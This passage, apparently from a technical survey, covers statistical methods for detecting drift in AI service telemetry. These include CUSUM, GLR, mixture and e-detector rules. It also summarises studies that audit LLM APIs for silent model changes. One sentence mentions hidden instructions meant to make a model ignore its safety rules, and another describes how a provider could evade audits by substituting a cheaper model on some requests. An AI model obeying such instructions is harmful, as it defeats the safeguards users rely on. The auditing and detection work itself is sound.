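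This result assumes sparse changes at random positions, and it reverses when all streams shift by the same amount. Suppose there are 100 streams and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. With the best possible test, a shift of 5 in one stream is as easy to detect as a shift of 7 in a single independent stream, because the operator can estimate the common noise from the other 99 streams and subtract it. A shift of 0.3 in all 100 streams is only as easy to detect as a shift of 0.4 in a single independent stream, because subtracting the common noise also subtracts the shift. If the 100 streams were independent, the equivalent shift would be 3.

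Whitening again requires an estimate of $\Sigma$. Halme and Koivunen note that whitening reduces correlated streams to the simple independent case only if the operator knows the baseline covariance or can estimate it accurately. Hall and Jin find that for noise with a regular structure over time, the baseline record has to be somewhat longer than the number of streams. For 10,000 series, that again means more than a month of stable operation. An operator with less data is probably better off with a few sums over sensible groups of machines, because a few days of readings are enough to estimate the covariance of those sums.

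## Combining signals over time: delay and false alarms

The methods above judge each round of readings by itself. A small lasting shift leaves a little evidence in every round, so an operator who adds up evidence over time can find changes that no single round reveals. The standard tool is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

### CUSUM

Let $f_0$ be the distribution of a reading when the system is healthy and $f_1$ its distribution after the change. For each reading $X_n$ the operator computes a log term, $\ell_n = \log f_1(X_n) - \log f_0(X_n)$, and adds it to a running total that starts from $W_0 = 0$ and never goes below zero:

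$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell_n).$$

The operator raises an alarm when $W_n$ exceeds a threshold $b$. The log term is positive if the reading is more likely under $f_1$ than under $f_0$, and negative if it is less likely. All logarithms are natural. For normally distributed readings with z-score $z$ and a drop in the mean of $\delta$ standard deviations, the log term equals $-\delta z - \delta^2/2$.

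In the chatbot case $\delta = 0.3$, so each check adds a log term of $-0.3z - 0.045$ to the running total. This term averages −0.045 while the machine is healthy and +0.045 after the change. Suppose a machine reports 4.10, 4.25, 4.12 and 4.30. The z-scores are −1, 0.5, −0.8 and 1, and the running total goes to 0.255, then 0.060, then 0.255. The last reading would take it to −0.09, so it is reset to zero. Without that floor, a long healthy period would push the total far below zero, and the evidence of a later fault would first have to bring it back up.

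Halme and Koivunen note that setting $b = \log\gamma$ guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$. For small shifts, this threshold is much higher than necessary. A target run length of 1,000 gives $b = 6.9$, but with $\delta = 0.3$ the actual run length at that threshold is around 31,000, and $b = 3.6$ would be enough to meet the target. Operators therefore usually set the threshold by simulation or with David Siegmund's standard approximation. The "tuned CUSUM" delays below are based on Siegmund's approximation.

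When each chart is set to give one false alarm in 370 checks, a CUSUM tuned to a drop of 0.3 standard deviations detects that drop after about 46 checks, or just under four hours. A Shewhart chart with only a lower limit takes about 150 checks, and the usual two-sided chart takes 253. Shewhart charts are faster for large shifts. They detect a drop of 3 standard deviations in about two checks, while the same CUSUM needs three or four, so it makes sense to run both types.

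### The least possible delay

The average of the log term after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$I = \int f_1(x)\,\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx,$$

which measures how much evidence one observation carries, on average, that the change has happened. For a normal reading that shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $I = \delta^2/2$. If several independent streams change, their divergences add up.

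For a long run length $\gamma$, no procedure can have a worst-case average delay much below

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{I}.$$

An alarm needs roughly $\log\gamma$ units of evidence, and each observation supplies about $I$ units, so the delay is at least about $\log\gamma / I$ observations. CUSUM reaches this bound when the operator knows $f_0$ and $f_1$. It is also exactly optimal at every run length if delay is measured as the worst case over both the time of the change and the readings before it.

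The table applies the formula to shifts of 0.3 with a run length of 1,000, assuming that the operator knows which streams are affected.

| Affected streams | Divergence $I$ | Delay by the formula | Delay of a tuned CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.045 | 154 | 65 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 15 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100, with correlation 0.05 | 0.76 | 9 | 7.5 |

The tuned CUSUM can beat the "bound" because the formula holds only in the limit of very long run lengths, and a run length of 1,000 is not long when each observation carries so little evidence. The formula is useful for comparing situations, but its predictions can be off by a factor of two or more. The last row uses the effective number of signals, which is about 17 here.

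Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, operators can reduce false alarms with little added delay. Going from one false alarm in 1,000 checks to one in 10,000 adds about 50 checks to the delay on a single machine, but only about three for the fleet in the last row.

### The cost of not knowing which streams changed

Operators seldom know in advance which machines a fault will affect. For example, a fault might shift 10 of 100 independent machines by 0.3. If the operator knew which ten, the formula would give a delay of 15 checks. Summing all 100 streams moves the standardised sum by only $10 \times 0.3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$, which is no better than watching one affected machine, and the delay is 154 checks.

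That figure also assumes the operator has tuned the CUSUM to a small shift in the sum. If the operator has instead tuned it to a drop of 0.3 on every machine, the ten affected machines add 0.45 per check on average, while the 90 healthy ones subtract 4.05. The running total then falls despite the real fault, and an alarm may come only by chance.

Another option is to run a CUSUM for every possible set of affected machines. Halme and Koivunen describe a way to do this while controlling false alarms. The operator gives each set a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and raises that set's threshold by the logarithm of one over its weight. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to choose 10 machines from 100. With equal weights, each threshold rises by 30.5, and the delay is about 83 checks. The delay would be somewhat shorter in practice, because sets that share most of their machines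 also share most of their evidence. If the number of affected machines is also unknown, there are $2^{100}$ sets, which is too many to run a CUSUM for each.

As with a single round of readings, grouping machines by software release avoids most of this added delay. With ten groups of ten and a fault that affects exactly one group, the operator needs only ten charts. Each threshold rises by $\log 10 = 2.3$, and the delay is about 20 checks instead of 15.

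### Rules for unknown changes

When no such grouping is available, the operator needs a rule that works reasonably well for many kinds of change. Yajun Mei proposed the simplest one, which runs a CUSUM on each stream and raises an alarm when the sum of the CUSUMs crosses a threshold. Each machine can update its own running total and send in one number. Because the totals are separate, the changes don't have to start at the same time. However, the operator has to specify the size of the shift beforehand, and healthy streams add noise to the sum.

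The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) removes the need to specify the shift. For every possible starting time $k$, it computes a z-score for each stream from all the readings since $k$,

$$U_{i,k,t} = \frac{z_{i,k+1} + \dots + z_{i,t}}{\sqrt{t-k}},$$

adds up $U^2/2$ over the streams, and takes the largest result over all $k$. This amounts to using the data to estimate the shift in each stream. There is no simple recursion, so in practice the search covers only a recent window, such as the last 200 observations.

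Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection*, modified the GLR for changes that affect only some streams. Their rule assumes that each stream is affected with probability $p_0$ and, for shifts in a known direction, uses

$$\max_{k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1 - p_0 + p_0\,e^{(U^+_{i,k,t})^2/2}\right),$$

where $U^+$ is $U$ if positive and zero otherwise. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a stream with $U = 1$ contributes 0.06 instead of the 0.5 it would contribute to the GLR, while a stream with $U = 4$ contributes 5.7 instead of 8. The mixture therefore suppresses most of the noise from healthy streams and keeps most of the strong evidence. In their simulations with 100 streams, the threshold for a run length of 5,000 was 53.5 for the GLR and only 19.5 for the mixture.

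The operator has to guess $p_0$, but a moderately wrong guess does little harm. When 30 of the 100 streams shifted by 1, the average delay was 3.2 observations with $p_0 = 0.3$ and 3.6 with $p_0 = 0.1$. Guessing too high generally does less harm than guessing too low. Xie and Siegmund also ran two versions side by side on 400 streams, one with $p_0$ at 0.02 and the other at 0.33, and compared the pair with a single version at 0.1. The pair detected a shift of 0.2 in 160 streams after 12.3 observations, compared with 14.4 for the single version, and a shift of 1.5 in one stream after 17.8, compared with 23.3.

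Higher criticism also works over time if the p-values come from each stream's CUSUM or a similar statistic, as in Gong and colleagues' procedure. After $\Delta$ observations, an affected stream carries as much evidence as a single reading with a shift $\sqrt{\Delta}$ times as large. The theoretical delay is therefore the time this accumulated shift takes to reach the detection boundary from the previous section. For 40 of 10,000 streams shifting by 0.3, that is about 21 observations. They prove that before then, a rule based on these p-values is, in the limit, no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed.

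The theory's results hold as the number of streams grows, and measured delays at realistic sizes are longer than it predicts. Its guarantee against false alarms covers only a period that is short compared with the logarithm of the number of streams, which is 9.2 for 10,000 streams. The thresholds used in practice come from simulation. Gong and colleagues also discard roughly the first 200 observations, while the statistic settles. With one observation every five minutes, the discarded period would last nearly 17 hours after every restart.

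### Estimating the shifts

The GLR pays a price for estimating many shifts at once. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound on what any procedure can achieve against shifts of unknown size in $K$ streams. In the worst case, the delay multiplied by $I$ is at least

$$\log\gamma + \frac{K}{2}\log\log\gamma$$

plus a term that stays bounded as the run length $\gamma$ grows. With $K = 100$ and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the first part is 6.9 and the second is 97, so most of the delay would come from not knowing the shifts.

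The bound is asymptotic, though, and the omitted term can be large when there are many streams. For a shift of 1 in one of 100 streams and a run length of 5,000, the two stated terms give a GLR delay of about 230 observations. Xie and Siegmund measured a delay of 52. Part of the difference is that they looked only for upward shifts, but the formula is still too inaccurate for planning a monitoring system of this size. It does explain why adding streams can slow detection when the rule treats each stream's shift as a separate unknown.

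James-Stein shrinkage reduces this cost. It is a way of estimating many averages at once by pulling them all towards a common value, and its total squared error is smaller on average than that of the plain averages, whatever the true values are. Halme, Veeravalli and Koivunen (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator*, used it in a CUSUM that estimates the shifts from the last $w$ readings. If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the vector of recent averages and $\mathbf{m}$ has the overall average in every position, the estimate is

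$$\hat{\boldsymbol\theta} = \mathbf{m} + \left(1 - \frac{K-3}{w\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{m}\rVert^2}\right)^{+}(\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{m}).$$

The more the streams agree with one another, the more strongly the formula pulls them together.

After a change, this CUSUM rises on average by $I$ minus half the squared error of the estimate. With plain averages, the squared error is $K/w$. For 100 streams shifting by 0.3, the CUSUM then doesn't rise on average unless the window is longer than 11 readings, and the paper's approximation gives a delay of about 21 checks with the best window. With shrinkage towards the overall average, the squared error falls to $3/w$ when all the shifts are equal, and the delay is three or four checks. Shrinkage works best for coherent drift like the chatbot's.

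The shrinkage target can also reflect the system's layout. If machines in the same release group shift together but the ten groups shift by different amounts, the squared error is $12/w$, and the delay is about six checks. A wrong guess about the structure adds little delay. Halme and colleagues simulated 20 sensors and two signal sources whose assumed positions were wrong by varying distances. A detector that relied entirely on the assumed positions was fastest when they were right but deteriorated quickly as the error grew. The shrinkage version was nearly as fast at first and slowed only modestly. Probably the best argument for this kind of structural aggregation is that an operator can use an imperfect map of the system without relying on it entirely.

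### Simulated comparisons

The next table gives average delays for 100 independent normal streams and a run length of 5,000. The first four rows are from Xie and Siegmund, for a shift of 1 standard deviation, and the last two are from Gong and colleagues.

| Rule | 1 stream affected | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest single-stream statistic | 25.5 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
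| GLR over all streams | 52.3 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixture, $p_0 = 0.1$ | 31.6 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Sum of local CUSUMs | 53.2 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Higher criticism | 16.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Sum of log p-values (Fisher) | 613 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The two sets of rows are only roughly comparable. Gong and colleagues' label for their setting implies shifts of about 3, but their delays for the mixture nearly match Xie and Siegmund's for a shift of 1. Their delays are also about one observation shorter throughout, so small differences between the sets mean nothing. In the simulations of higher criticism, taking the smallest p-value instead gave a delay of 18.2, compared with 25.5 for Xie and Siegmund's maximum, which suggests that much of higher criticism's lead in the first column comes from the statistic computed within each stream.

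Fisher's method does very badly on sparse changes, and it gets worse as the number of streams grows. When 100 of 10,000 streams changed, it took 263 observations to detect the change, compared with 6.7 for higher criticism and 4.0 for the mixture. An operator who adds up log p-values across a large fleet could easily miss a fault that affects one per cent of it.

In the 100-stream simulation from the previous section, Halme and Koivunen compared six rules with a run length of about 1,000. They drew each affected stream's shift at random, then rescaled the shifts to keep the total evidence per observation the same ($I = ½$). Three rules designed for sparse changes did best when one stream was affected: the mixture; a rule by Hock Peng Chan, which discounts evidence too weak to be reliable; and OCD, which tests several shift sizes at once and discards weak results. The James-Stein CUSUM improved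 as the change spread to more streams. The GLR and the CUSUM with plain averages each performed about the same however many streams were affected, and specialised rules clearly beat the GLR at both extremes of sparsity.

When all 100 streams changed in that simulation, the typical shift was only 0.1 standard deviations, which is very hard to detect in a single stream. But almost a third of the shifts went in the opposite direction from the rest, so the simulation tested dense change more than drift in one direction. An earlier simulation by Halme and colleagues used 20 streams, with equal shifts in the affected streams and a run length of 2,000. The GLR detected very sparse changes faster, and the James-Stein rules were faster once about 40 per cent of the streams had changed.

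*A Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Chen, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) computes a Shiryaev-Roberts statistic for each stream. This statistic is similar to CUSUM but sums the likelihood ratios over all possible starting times instead of taking the largest. The method sorts the statistics from largest to smallest, multiplies the $k$th by a weight $w(k)$ and adds the results. Weights that increase with $k$ emphasise the streams with the least evidence. This makes sense for dense changes, because even the lowest statistics rise when every stream has shifted.

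They tested 100 streams with shifts of 0.5 and a run length of 1,000. With three streams affected, the weight $\log(1+k)$ was narrowly the fastest, taking 47 observations, while $k^4$ took 108. The fastest weight was $k$ with 5 to 20 streams affected and $k^2$ with 30 to 70. With all 100 affected, $k^4$ took 7.8 observations and $k$ took 12. The pattern was much the same when they replaced the likelihood ratios with scores from neural networks. However, they trained those networks on 30,000 samples from before the change and 30,000 from after it, and operators rarely have that many examples of a new fault.

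None of these weights looks good for detecting coherent drift in a known direction. A CUSUM on the plain sum of the same 100 streams, tuned to a movement of 1 standard deviation in the sum, would take about two observations with all 100 affected. With 20 affected it would take about 10, compared with 25 for the best of the rank weights. It would be slower than the rank weights with 10 affected (39 against 32) and nearly useless with three (300 against 47). The earlier advice to pair a plain sum with a rule for sparse changes therefore still applies, and the second rule can be the mixture or higher criticism.

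### Where telemetry breaks the assumptions

All these results assume that readings are independent over time and that the operator knows the baseline. Neither is true of most telemetry, and small errors affect CUSUM more than a Shewhart chart because CUSUM accumulates them.

**Autocorrelation.** If each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically, sums over long periods have three times the variance they would have with independent readings. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.3 and designed to give a false alarm about every 1,000 checks then gives one about every 100. Halme and colleagues suggest removing the correlation, for example by charting each reading minus half the previous one. This restores the intended false-alarm rate, but the transformed readings carry only a third as much evidence of a lasting shift, so the delay given by the formula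 triples. Checking more often doesn't help much if the new readings largely repeat the old ones.

Pooling signals across machines amplifies daily cycles just as it amplifies faults. Suppose that quality dips by 0.02 points every evening because users ask harder questions. On one machine, the dip is 0.2 standard deviations, which few operators would notice. On the standardised sum of 100 otherwise independent machines, it is 2 standard deviations at every check for several hours, so a CUSUM raises an alarm every evening. Charting the residuals from the daily pattern solves this, but estimating the pattern precisely enough requires several weeks of history.

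A one-day baseline of five-minute readings determines a machine's mean to within about 0.06 standard deviations. An error of that size changes the true run length of the CUSUM above from 1,000 to 440 or 2,600, depending on its direction. With a week of readings, the range is about 720 to 1,400. These figures assume independent readings, so real baselines have to be longer still.

**Contaminated baselines.** If the fault was present on two of the seven baseline days, the baseline mean is too low, and the apparent drop is 0.21 instead of 0.3. This raises the average detection delay on one machine from 65 checks to about 105. If the fault was present all week, no comparison with that week can reveal it.

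A baseline built from the previous seven days absorbs slow drift, as the earlier example of a steadily declining service showed, and pooling streams only partly solves this. Suppose quality falls by 0.0005 points a day on all 100 machines. Each day's readings are then 0.002 points below the rolling baseline, or about 0.08 standard deviations of the fleet sum when the correlation between machines is 0.05. A fleet CUSUM tuned to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation would raise an alarm about every 500 checks instead of every 1,000, and operators are unlikely to notice the difference. After a year, quality has fallen by 0.18 points, six times the drop in the chatbot case. To catch this, operators can also keep a fixed baseline from the last version that people checked and approved, and chart the rolling baseline against it.

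**Staggered changes.** A release may take hours to reach every machine, but the GLR and the mixture search for a single starting time. Xie and Siegmund point out that Mei's sum could be useful here. In their simulations, all affected streams changed at once, which put Mei's sum at a disadvantage. Even so, in the table above it was only one or two observations slower than the GLR when 30 or more streams had changed, a small delay if rollouts take several hours.

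Sometimes the operator chooses to leave some streams unwatched, for instance because grading answers is expensive. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for watching one stream at a time. The operator follows a stream until its CUSUM either crosses the threshold or returns to zero, and moves on to the next stream if it returns to zero. With a larger budget, the operator can watch the streams with the highest CUSUMs and add a small constant to the others' CUSUMs each round, so that no stream goes unwatched for long.

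Other gaps are harder to handle because they are related to the fault. If 95 machines score 4.20 and five failing ones score 3.80, the fleet average is 4.18. If the failing machines then stop reporting, the average rises to 4.20 and the service appears to have recovered. The number of machines reporting should therefore be a separate stream.

### Guarantees with weaker assumptions

Some methods control false alarms without assuming normal or independent readings. Halme and Koivunen describe a framework by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo that builds a statistic called an e-detector by replacing the likelihood ratio in CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts with an e-process. An e-process is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 while the system is healthy, even if the operator decides when to stop by looking at the data.

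For the chatbot, let $\bar{x}_n$ be the fleet's average score at check $n$, and define "healthy" to mean that its expected value, given everything observed so far, is at least 4.20. A simple e-detector starts from $M_0 = 0$ and updates

$$M_n = (M_{n-1} + 1)\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(4.20 - \bar{x}_n)\bigr)$$

with a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.25, so that the last factor can't become negative even if every answer scores 5. While the system is healthy, that factor has an expected value of at most 1, and $M_n$ grows by at most 1 per check on average. If the operator raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches 1,000, the average time to a false alarm must therefore be at least 1,000 checks. This holds for any distribution of scores between 1 and 5 and any correlation between machines.

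Detection is slower with this guarantee. With $\lambda = 1.25$, a drop to 4.17 makes the last factor about 1.04 on average, and $M_n$ takes around 100 checks to climb from zero to 1,000. The formula for normal readings gives 9 checks with the same 100 machines and a correlation of 0.05. Versions that also use the variability of the scores could shorten the delay. The guarantee also doesn't solve the daily-cycle problem. If the expected score falls to 4.18 every evening, the system is no longer "healthy" by this definition, and if the operator lowers the limit to 4.15 to allow for that, a drop to 4.17 counts as healthy too.

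### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that drift occurs on 1 day in 200, and that the monitoring system detects it 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of healthy days. In 2,000 days there are 10 with drift, and the system detects 9 of them. It also raises about 20 false alarms on the 1,990 healthy days, so only 9 of 29 alarms, or 31 per cent, are real. The system is fairly good by most standards, but most of its alarms are false because healthy days are so much more common.

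The run length of 1,000 used in many of the simulations above would be far worse in this setting. With one check every five minutes, there would be a false alarm every three and a half days on average, and at least one on about a quarter of healthy days. Fewer than 2 per cent of days with an alarm would then be days with real drift. Reducing false alarms to 1 per cent of days requires a run length of about 29,000 checks. On a single machine, that raises the average delay for a shift of 0.3 from 65 checks to 137, an increase of six hours. For the fleet of 100 with a correlation of 0.05, the delay rises from 7.5 checks to about 12, an increase of roughly 20 minutes. Besides speeding up detection, pooling therefore lets the operator set a threshold high enough that people have reason to take the alarms seriously.

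No threshold can guarantee a given share of real alarms without some assumption about how often drift occurs. Halme and Koivunen discuss rules that limit the expected share of false detections when each stream has its own change. To keep that share below 5 per cent whenever the changes happen, a rule must have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising an alarm on a system that stays healthy forever. The known rules of this kind raise their thresholds over time, so late changes can take very long to detect. The alternative is to estimate the frequency of drift from past incidents, but a service with only two or three can't estimate it with any precision.

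A second check on different data is often a better use of effort than a stricter threshold. In the example with 29 alarms, suppose the operator runs a fixed set of test questions after each one, which confirms 90 per cent of real drifts and 10 per cent of false alarms. About 8 real alarms and 2 false ones remain, so 80 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real. This works only if the test does not share the noise that caused the first alarm. Grading the same evening's traffic again would usually confirm a false alarm.

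## Experiments with injected or simulated drift in AI systems

The delays in the previous section come from formulas and simulated streams of numbers. Researchers have also tested detectors on working AI models by deliberately changing a model or its inputs and counting how often the detector finds the change. Because they know what changed and when, they can count both misses and false alarms, which operators of a live service can rarely do.

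### Shifted images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early comparison of drift detectors on image classifiers. They used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. They added noise to some or all of the test images, rotated and zoomed them, or removed images of one class. Each detector received between 10 and 10,000 images, and the researchers recorded whether it found a difference from the unaltered data at a significance level of 5 per cent.

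They mainly asked how to combine many measurements. Both approaches reduced each image to a short list of numbers. One tested each number separately and applied Bonferroni's method to the smallest p-value. The other applied a single multivariate test, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), to the whole list. To their surprise, the two did about equally well. With 100 images, the best version of the separate tests detected 47 per cent of the shifts and the best version of the MMD test detected 43 per cent. With 1,000 images, the figures were 70 and 61 per cent.

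The Bonferroni correction reduced sensitivity only a little here, partly because there were few tests. The best version tested the classifier's ten outputs, so each test used a significance level of 0.5 per cent instead of 5. For a normally distributed reading, that raises the detection threshold only from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations. With 10,000 telemetry series, the threshold would be about 4.6.

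Neither approach detected weak changes well. With 1,000 images, the separate tests found 96 per cent of large shifts but only 40 per cent of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, they found the faintest noise only 10 per cent of the time. Bonferroni's method suits sparse changes, and Rabanser and colleagues did not try summing the evidence across tests, so it is unclear whether pooling would have found more of the faint shifts.

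The tests also flagged harmless differences. In the digit collection, they detected that the sixes in the test set were drawn slightly differently from those in the training set, although the classifier handled both well. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that look least like the training data and checking the classifier's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. After an alarm, an operator could similarly have people grade the most unusual answers first.

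### Changed language models behind an interface

Later work has applied the same kind of test to language models. Most users reach these models through a provider's API, and the provider can change the model without telling them. It might quantize the model (store its weights at lower precision to save memory), fine-tune it (train it further) or replace it with a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two samples of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service. They used MMD again, with a measure of similarity suited to text. Let $k$ be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, let $y$ and $y'$ be two answers from the trusted copy, and let $w$ and $w'$ be two from the service. Then

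$$\mathrm{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(w,w')] - 2\,E[k(y,w)].$$

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 10 of 50 positions on average, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service agree at only 8. The MMD is then $10 + 10 - 16 = 4$. To get a p-value, the researchers drew many pairs of samples from the trusted copy alone and counted how often the MMD between them was at least that large.

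With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of flagging a real change) of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Its power was much lower against fp16 models, which lose less precision. It also had more than 50 per cent power against a model fine-tuned on computer code, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on one subject evidently changes a model's answers on other subjects, and that kind of change should affect many streams at once.

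A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is reasonable for a single audit, but an operator who ran the test every hour would get a false alarm about every 20 hours.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for much smaller changes at a much lower cost. Their detector sends the letter "x" and requests one token. It reads the log probabilities that some services report for the most likely tokens, averages each over ten requests, and takes the mean absolute difference from the baseline. They tested it with a benchmark they built, TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, deleting weights, or adding noise to them. They applied TinyChange to five open models and compared their detector with model equality testing and with a set of 100 algebra questions.

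In the table below, AUC is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC over 290 altered models | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

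The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their lower cost. Model equality testing does worse here than its original results suggest, probably because many of TinyChange's alterations are much subtler than the quantization and watermarking in the earlier test. A detector's success rate depends as much on which changes the researchers inject as on the detector, so figures from different experiments are hard to compare.

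### Five weak signals from one model

Only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that needs only the answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

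A model gives each possible token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the highest. If two tokens lead the rest and their scores differ by $\Delta$, the model picks the leading one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}}$$

at temperature $\tau$. Suppose a small change to the model turns an exact tie into a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50 per cent to 50.25 per cent, and it would take about 160,000 answers for that difference to reach two standard deviations. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises to 99.995 per cent, and a few answers are enough. If one token was far ahead to begin with, the same change has no visible effect at low temperature.

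The researchers find border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, then collect three answers per prompt in each later test.

One border input is weak evidence because, even if the tie still holds, three answers are identical a quarter of the time by chance. If five prompts behave independently and their ties still hold, each of the five gives three identical answers in only one of 1,024 tests on average, whereas a change that breaks every tie produces this result almost every time. The favoured token can differ from prompt to prompt, so the method measures how far each prompt's answers have moved and ignores the direction. In the experiments, five prompts with ten answers each worked better than one prompt with 50.

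On altered versions of nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The next-best method that used only answers, a low-temperature version of model equality testing, reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Border inputs detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

Neither paper reports an average run length, but it can be roughly estimated from the AUC. If scores for changed and unchanged models follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 means the centres of the curves are 1.8 standard deviations apart. With a threshold that gives one false alarm in 1,000 hourly tests, or about one every six weeks, each test has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the change, and detection takes about 10 hours on average. At an AUC of 0.61, it takes about 12 days.

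This assumes that all changes are equally hard to find. An average AUC of 0.9 could also mean that the detector separates four-fifths of the changes perfectly and does no better than chance on the rest. Waiting longer would not help it find that remaining fifth.

### Changes that are hard to detect

Quantization can be especially hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three tests on 4-bit and 8-bit versions of three small models. None reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, although all three detected hidden instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety rules well.

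Benchmark scores are even less sensitive when an auditor can run the benchmark only a few times. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider can make detection harder still by substituting a cheaper model on only some requests, chosen at random. Suppose the original model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and the substitute 68 per cent. If the provider always uses the substitute, an auditor needs about 2,100 questions for the drop to reach two standard deviations. If it uses the substitute for one request in ten, the drop is a tenth as large and the auditor needs about 210,000 questions. The same arithmetic applies when a fault affects a tenth of the requests in a large service.

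A test that raises no alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. The paper warns that a pass does not prove a service provides the model it claims, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

### Detectors on live services

All three groups of researchers also ran their detectors on commercial services, where the true changes were unknown. Because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, Gao and colleagues could compare each service with a trusted copy. They flagged 11 of 31 services in the summer of 2024. At the strict significance level they used, chance would account for less than one of those, so most of the 11 probably differed from the published weights. The services that differed were not necessarily worse, since on a set of programming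 tasks the size of the difference in answers explained only 39 per cent of the variation in the difference in accuracy.

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and the other two said they could not share details. Chauvin and colleagues also used border inputs to check 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight changes. A public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when the provider redirected requests to an entirely different model.

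The two live studies were designed to find sudden changes. The log-probability study compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and raised an alarm only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Like the rolling baselines described earlier, this comparison largely hides slow drift. The border-input study used a fixed baseline, but it counted a change only after four days on one side of a threshold and four days on the other. The 37 and eight changes they detected are therefore poor estimates of how often slow drift occurs.

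### The Agent Stability Index

The detectors above reduce similar measurements from one model to a single score. An operator of agents has to combine very different ones, such as tool calls, disagreements between agents and human corrections. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for this, with 12 measures in four groups:

- response consistency (weight 0.30): similarity of answers to equivalent inputs, stability of reasoning steps, and calibration of confidence;
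- tool usage (0.25): which tools the agents choose, in what order, and with what parameters;
- coordination between agents (0.25): agreement rate, messages needed to hand over a task, and whether agents keep to their roles;
- behavioural boundaries (0.20): stability of output length, new kinds of error, and the rate of human intervention.

The index scales each measure from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfect stability, averages the three measures in each group, and adds up the weighted group averages. Each window covers 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

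In an index like this, good values in one group can offset very poor values in another. The index starts at 0.94 in Rath's simulated control group. The table shows how far one of the index's four groups would have to fall to trigger an alarm if all four started at that level and the other three stayed there.

| Group that deteriorates | Weight | Level that triggers an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response consistency | 0.30 | below 0.31 |
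| Tool usage | 0.25 | below 0.18 |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | below 0.18 |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | none; the index is 0.752 when the group is at 0 |

Every measure in the last group could fall to zero without triggering an alarm, because the index would stay just above its threshold. Output length could vary wildly, new kinds of error could appear everywhere, and people could have to correct every interaction. The paper calls human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", but that measure carries only a third of the group's weight. If it alone fell from 0.94 to 0, the index would fall to 0.88.

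A weighted sum works better for coherent drift. If all 12 measures fall from 0.94 to 0.74, the index does too, and it raises an alarm. But the paper does not show how much the index varies when the agents are healthy, so the false-alarm rate at the 0.75 threshold is unknown. If the healthy standard deviation were 0.02, the threshold would be 9.5 standard deviations below the normal value of 0.94, and the index would miss most small drifts. If it were 0.10, the threshold would be only 1.9 below, and false alarms would be common.

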